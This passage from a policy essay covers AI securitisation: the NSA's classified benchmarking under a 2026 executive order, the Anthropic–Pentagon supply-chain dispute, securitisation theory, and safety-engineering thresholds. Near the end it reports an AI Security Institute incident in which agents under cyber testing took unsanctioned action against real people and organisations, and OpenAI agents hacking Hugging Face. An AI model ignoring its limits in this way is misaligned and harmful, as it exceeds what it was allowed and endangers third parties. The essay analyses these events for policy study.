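The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights. A spy who copies them can run the model without the company's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Officials now share Aschenbrenner's worry about theft, which may have influenced policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 directing defence and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology.

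Some tests also depend on secret knowledge. To find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers must know which of its answers are correct, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Publishing the questions might show a would-be bomb maker what to look for. Similar problems arise with tests involving dangerous pathogens or unpatched software flaws.

These are good reasons to hide model weights, test questions and dangerous answers, but much weaker reasons to hide whether a model failed, what officials did about it or what a contract allows. A test result alone could show a foreign government which model is worth stealing, but companies already advertise how capable their models are.

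### The National Security Agency's new role

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, put part of this testing under an intelligence agency. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires officials to create a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at hacking, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting White House and civilian cybersecurity officials.

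Companies can choose to ask whether a model is covered, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence for releasing a model.

The benchmarking process is classified, but the order leaves open whether decisions about individual models will be classified too. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't require them to report to Congress or the public, though it allows them to publish a list of covered models. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, expects the process to work as a classified intelligence function because the NSA Director, rather than a civilian regulator, makes the final decision.

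The tests also cover only models that are good at hacking, so a model would not be covered just because it could help design a pathogen or deceived its developers. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety towards protecting AI systems and infrastructure from attack.

The government has stronger powers than this voluntary scheme suggests, as its export control on Anthropic's Fable showed in the same month. In late July Sam Altman was in Washington to press for a quick release of the model that had just hacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). His trip suggests he thought officials could block or delay it, but it doesn't show that they had a formal role in the decision.

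Stopping a model that makes hacking too easy may be a sensible precaution. But if the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it equally to every company. This is especially worrying when officials stop a model from a company that is suing them, as Anthropic was.

The United States has previously given one agency the job of both promoting and regulating a dangerous technology. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and licensed the stations, while also making material for nuclear weapons. In 1965 it chose not to publish an updated study of how severe a reactor accident could be, and released the papers only in 1973, after critics invoked the Freedom of Information Act. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

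The NSA has a similar conflict of interest. It belongs to the War Department, which wants the newest models in use within 30 days of release. It also breaks into foreign networks, so it might want to use a model that is dangerously good at hacking. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, it isn't responsible for building up a commercial industry, but it also can't refuse a licence under the order. Congress could keep the NSA's testers and let a civilian regulator make the decisions and explain them in public. That would have drawbacks too. Supporters of nuclear power, for example, have long blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for delays.

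### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who decides how the military may use a model. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had been using a version of Claude built for national security work. Anthropic's terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a term allowing "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Such a term lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own rules prohibit it.

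Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the negotiations. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until the 27th to agree. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, or might obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

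Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks the same day. It said it had secured limits on autonomous killing and spying on Americans, but according to The Intercept the deal allows any use the government considers legal.

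In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of them, along with Trump's order and the ban on contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The government had offered only a four-page memorandum as justification, and had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also thought it inconsistent to call Anthropic a threat days after proposing to treat it as essential to national security. But she accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

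On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation two to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic can't switch off a model the military is already running, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The Pentagon had also become suspicious after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, though Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds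 Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions on AI.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

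Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

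### Punishment, or civilian control of the military?

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in the appeal, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Some people who dislike military AI accept part of this argument. Khlaaf, for example, finds it worrying that companies make decisions in warfare that should be the state's.

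Anthropic's restrictions gave it little veto power, though, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude, so on a classified network it would have had to trust the Pentagon to keep its word. The restrictions were therefore also a weaker safeguard than Anthropic's supporters might suppose.

The government had a better argument about training. In the San Francisco case it said that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its models to suit its own moral views, Lawfare reported, and a commander can't rely on a model that might unexpectedly refuse an order. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But nobody can fully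 inspect OpenAI's or Google's models either, so the argument can't by itself explain why the government singled out Anthropic. The government also needs a reason to trust Anthropic less than other companies, and the executive's questions about the operation abroad are weak evidence for that.

The two restrictions also deserve different treatment. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly because Claude would make mistakes, which is an engineering safety concern. A buyer should want a manufacturer to raise such concerns, and the Pentagon could have tested the claim, although it had recently cut the office that independently tests weapons. The objection to mass surveillance was also partly about errors, but it was mainly about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens, a question on which an AI company has no special authority.

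An elected government was entitled to reject Anthropic's terms, end the contract and buy from OpenAI instead. The appeals court went further and let the government keep Claude out of the department's supply chain, including contractors' systems, without examining each use. Whether or not the full court agrees, that ruling doesn't justify the ban on contractors doing non-military business with Anthropic. That ban looks like punishment, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

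Contract terms that allow "any lawful use" give the public little control where the law is out of date or where government lawyers interpret it in secret. Congress could decide when the military may use AI to kill without human approval or to analyse Americans' data in bulk. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, whereas a company can drop its own restrictions to win a contract.

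## Do AI safety advocates strengthen the complex by calling AI a national-security problem?

People who warn about advanced AI often tell governments that it threatens national security, because politicians who ignore warnings about product safety may listen to warnings about security. Some critics say this argument backfires by helping the armed forces, intelligence agencies and their suppliers take control of AI, which they think makes it more dangerous. Several of these critics also fear that humans will lose control of AI, so the dispute is partly between people who share that concern.

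### What it means to securitise AI

The theory behind the criticism comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), in which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde studied how an issue becomes a security issue, a process they called securitisation. Someone with authority declares a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the state, and then proposes measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow, such as secrecy, emergency spending or force. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it.

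Gideon Futerman, co-author of *The Manhattan Trap*, gives the example of a coal plant near a border that kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the plant, but if a missile kills five people there, bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility. The theory is about how people treat a danger, so it can't show whether the danger is real.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, applied the theory to threats to all of humanity. His dissertation abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, distinguishes "humanity securitisation", which presents such a threat as common to all countries, from "national securitisation", which presents it as a matter of one nation's power and survival. Sears argued that when the national description prevails, great powers fear each other more than the shared threat.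 His cases were the failure to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

That pattern doesn't prove that the national description causes the failure. Countries that already distrust each other are likely both to talk about national security and to refuse to cooperate. Sears partly allowed for this by including the stability of the balance of power among the influences on which description wins. Scholars also disagree about how often appeals to the security of all humanity have worked. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that every attempt to securitise nuclear weapons or climate change on behalf of all humanity has failed so far, and that existing studies struggle to explain why. Futerman counts nuclear non-proliferation, the ozone layer and biological weapons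 as at least partial successes.

Biological weapons are a mixed case. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 partly because his advisers saw little military use for the weapons. A national-security argument can lead to restraint if a government decides that a weapon isn't worth having.

### Forecasts that help to come true

In 2024 Futerman used Sears's distinction to criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which forecast a government-led AI project. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Three of its seven uses of "existential" described the race with China, and only one clearly referred to the danger from AI itself.

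Futerman's main objection was that Aschenbrenner presented the project as inevitable, although it would happen only if officials came to believe that the nation's survival required it. By telling them so, Aschenbrenner made the project more likely. Futerman also doubted that officials would stop once they had a safe lead, as Aschenbrenner hoped they would. During the Cold War, American officials worried about a "missile gap" when the United States was ahead. Scientists who wanted international control of the atomic bomb lost influence once the security establishment took over the subject.

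Later events have weakened one part of this argument, Futerman's suggestion that very advanced AI might cost so much that only an alarmed government would pay for it, so that without the alarm it would arrive later. Anthropic alone has committed $417 billion to future leases without a national project.

Anton Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025) explains why so many people might make the same forecast. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, uses "securitisation" to mean any shift of AI development, or decisions about it, from civilian to national-security circles. Leading developers gain from such a shift because new competitors can't easily match their security arrangements and government contacts. Defence firms gain contracts that tend to last. Safety advocates gain a hearing from Republicans, who are reluctant to regulate a commercial technology but might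 agree to make a strategic one safer.

Think tanks then adapt to the forecast by recasting their proposals in terms of security, and funders support those proposals. Before long, most policy advice assumes that the security agencies will be in charge. This account doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest or wrong about the dangers.

In early 2025 Leicht thought the shift was still avoidable. The Pentagon's AI contracts were tiny, and private investors were paying for progress. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Leicht wanted people to debate the shift before it happened because he thought nobody could undo it afterwards. Companies would defend their contracts, the Pentagon would defend its budget, and officials could dismiss outside experts for lacking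 access to classified information.

### A plan for mutual sabotage

Leicht was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper published the week before. It proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country came close to building AI that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. Since each country would expect this, none would gain by rushing ahead.

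The three authors closely fit Leicht's account of who benefits. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt had chaired the government's commission on AI while investing in the industry. Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which on 5 March 2025 announced a contract for the Pentagon's main project to use AI in military planning (Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025)). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarised their view by calling superintelligence "inescapably" a national-security matter. Leicht objected to this kind of certainty.

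Their conclusions fit less well. Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* that the three warned a Manhattan Project for AI could backfire. One might expect a defence contractor to welcome such a project. Officials were already using the comparison. A congressional commission had proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in November 2024, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had called the AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* can't have given them the idea, but *Situational Awareness* might have, since it came out five months before the commission's proposal.

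The plan could still make AI more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call deterrence promising because it would slow both sides down, but warn it could lead to military escalation. If companies secured their projects very well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent. This is awkward for the many safety advocates who want both deterrence and better protection of model weights.

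### The British institute drops "safety"

On 14 February 2025, three weeks before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

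Some safety advocates did not welcome this. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety in Washington, complained in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared this to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned in her *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to military AI being approved before it was ready.

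The AI Security Institute has largely continued to study malfunctions, despite fears that it would stop. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. According to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the UK government still funds research on loss of control through its Alignment Project. In May 2026, the institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

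The British government may also have chosen the new name more to avoid hostility to the word "safety" than out of enthusiasm for "security". That same week in Paris, US vice-president JD Vance had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government wanted good relations with Washington, so it had an obvious reason to choose another word.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

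In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and safety organisations of using talk of an arms race and existential risk to replace the standards of safety engineering with weaker ones of their own. They call this "safety revisionism".

Their model of how to do it properly is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr separated risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act to reduce it. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. The design target was far lower, about a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards. Starr thought engineers in a democracy should estimate the risk and let society decide how much to accept.

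Once there is a threshold, engineers use a safety case to show that a system meets it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For software that recommends military targets, it would have to cover failures such as outdated maps and show that the people checking the recommendations had enough time to catch errors.

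Industrial engineers often express thresholds as safety integrity levels (SILs), which apply to equipment that must work when something goes wrong. Khlaaf and Myers West set out these levels in a table. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability that the equipment fails when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
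| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank becomes dangerous once a year, and only a safety valve prevents an explosion. If the valve fails once in 100 demands, the tank will explode about once a century instead of once a year. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) puts a failure rate of exactly 1 percent in SIL 1, because SIL 2 requires a lower rate. If the public will accept only one explosion in 5,000 years, the valve must fail 50 times less often, or no more than once in 5,000 demands, which is SIL 3.

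An AI model that was right 99 percent of the time would do very well on many benchmarks. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If a model that accurate had chosen them all and nobody had caught its mistakes, about ten would have been wrong.

A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target set beforehand. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies reverse this order. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, derives the target from the safety case. In other documents, companies promise to show that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or saying how small the probability must be. Companies also test general capabilities, such as solving puzzles, but these tests reveal little about whether a model can do a particular military job. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that nobody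 certifies a "generic" vehicle, because aircraft and cars have to meet different safety requirements.

The complaint about missing thresholds seems right, but the table is harder to apply to AI than to a valve. Its percentages concern hardware that fails at random, for instance by wearing out. A model's errors are more systematic. The same kind of image may fool it every time, and an enemy can search for such images. Engineers usually handle systematic errors in ordinary software by requiring more rigorous development methods at higher levels, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a model that learns its behaviour from data.

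Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as the standard, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on averages. But if analysts with a flawed tool killed fewer civilians than analysts without it, a commander would need a strong reason not to use it.

They also point out that military rivalry doesn't have to lower standards, which critics of the military-industrial complex tend to overlook. Starr and his colleagues developed strict risk analysis during a nuclear arms race, and Starr had worked on the Hiroshima bomb. The example is less reassuring than they suggest, because Starr published his best-known work on acceptable risk in 1969, fifteen years after Congress had opened nuclear power to private companies. At the time, the Atomic Energy Commission was withholding its updated accident study.

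### Would it have happened anyway?

Khlaaf and Myers West show that companies talk about a race with China and use safety terms loosely, but not that the first caused the second. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the documents they criticise, in September 2023, almost two years before its agreement with the Pentagon. A company that sells a general-purpose model also has a commercial reason to prefer general tests, since it can't write a safety case for every use its customers might find.

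Military demand for AI has sources other than safety advocacy. The Pentagon started Project Maven, its best-known effort to analyse images with AI, in 2017, when few people in Washington were discussing superintelligence. In his January memorandum, Pete Hegseth told commanders to worry less about imperfect alignment, which is close to the opposite of what safety advocates recommend. There is reasonably good evidence that officials use rivalry with China to excuse weaker testing, but very little that they use the fear of human extinction that way. Khlaaf and Myers West combine the two arguments, which makes the case against safety advocates look stronger than it is.

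*Superintelligence Strategy* poses another difficulty for them. Hendrycks and his co-authors urged governments to keep the risk close to three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton recalled setting for the chance that an atomic bomb would destroy the world. This strict numerical threshold still fails Starr's other test, because three technologists proposed it and no public body has agreed to it. No one knows how to show that an AI project meets it, either.

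Since 2025 it has become much harder to dismiss loss of control as "speculative". In July 2026, the month in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Britain's renamed AI Security Institute was testing agents' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters switched off when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. Agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had made the tasks very hard, and faulty set-ups had made it appear to some agents that no permitted solution existed. But Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in some runs agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

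After these incidents, a competent hazard analysis of an AI agent has to include the possibility that the agent will ignore its limits, which Khlaaf and Myers West had called a "speculative ascription of autonomy". The incidents don't show that AI will cause human extinction. Khlaaf and Myers West could also fairly answer that problems like faulty test set-ups and open internet connections are what safety engineers look for. The incidents support both sides' main concerns and give them a reason to work together.

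Safety advocates can therefore reply that they describe AI as a security threat because it is one. They can also point to results. Although the Trump administration dislikes AI regulation, the president signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, which provides for government testing of models before release. The danger of hacking persuaded officials. Leicht's *Locked Down* (August 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent got involved because small banks feared cyberattacks, and that David Sacks, who opposed the original version of the order, won only a short delay and a shorter review period.

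But the same order also shows a drawback of the security argument. Its hacking tests are classified, and advocates who wanted independent tests for deception or loss of control got nothing from it. Hacking would probably have brought the security agencies into AI regardless of what anyone wrote in 2024 or 2025. If advocates had any influence, it was more likely on the form of the response, because officials who had heard for two years that AI was a national-security issue had a ready reason to turn to the NSA.

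### Spreading the power around

Leicht himself had largely stopped resisting securitisation by August 2026. He now expects it to happen and calls his position "optimistic fatalism". He thinks the risks are real and that states won't tolerate a technology that lets private groups attack critical infrastructure. He describes a ratchet in which an incident frightens officials, they overreact, critics force a partial retreat, and some of the new control remains. The export control on Anthropic's Fable is one of his examples. He thinks no sensible developer will again release a frontier model without asking the government first.

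This is a striking change after he had urged people to stop treating securitisation as inevitable. By his earlier reasoning, his new forecast could add a little to the trend towards securitisation. But he has better evidence than the 2025 forecasters had, because the government has already imposed restrictions.

Leicht now wants to disperse the power that securitisation creates. Within the executive branch, he wants to keep civilian bodies involved, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department. Otherwise, he fears, intelligence agencies will classify the relevant information and then argue that only they know enough to decide. He also wants protection for whistleblowers, and accident investigators who can compel evidence, like those who investigate plane crashes. He wants Congress to legislate soon, even if imperfectly, because laws written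 in a panic tend to give the executive more power. His example is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

Outside government, Leicht puts his hopes in independent evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research. If they become better than the NSA at testing models, officials will find it harder to argue that only a secret agency is competent to do it. He admits that none of this would stop a government determined to take control. His approach also relies on organisations whose methods Khlaaf and Myers West distrust, and which still depend on companies for access, as METR did on OpenAI.

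Better evaluators would not settle Starr's question either. They can measure how often a model fails or ignores its limits, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West want bodies that include legislators, judges and civil society to make that decision. Leicht's preferred bill, the FRONTIER Act, would write outside evaluators into law, but Congress has not passed it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.
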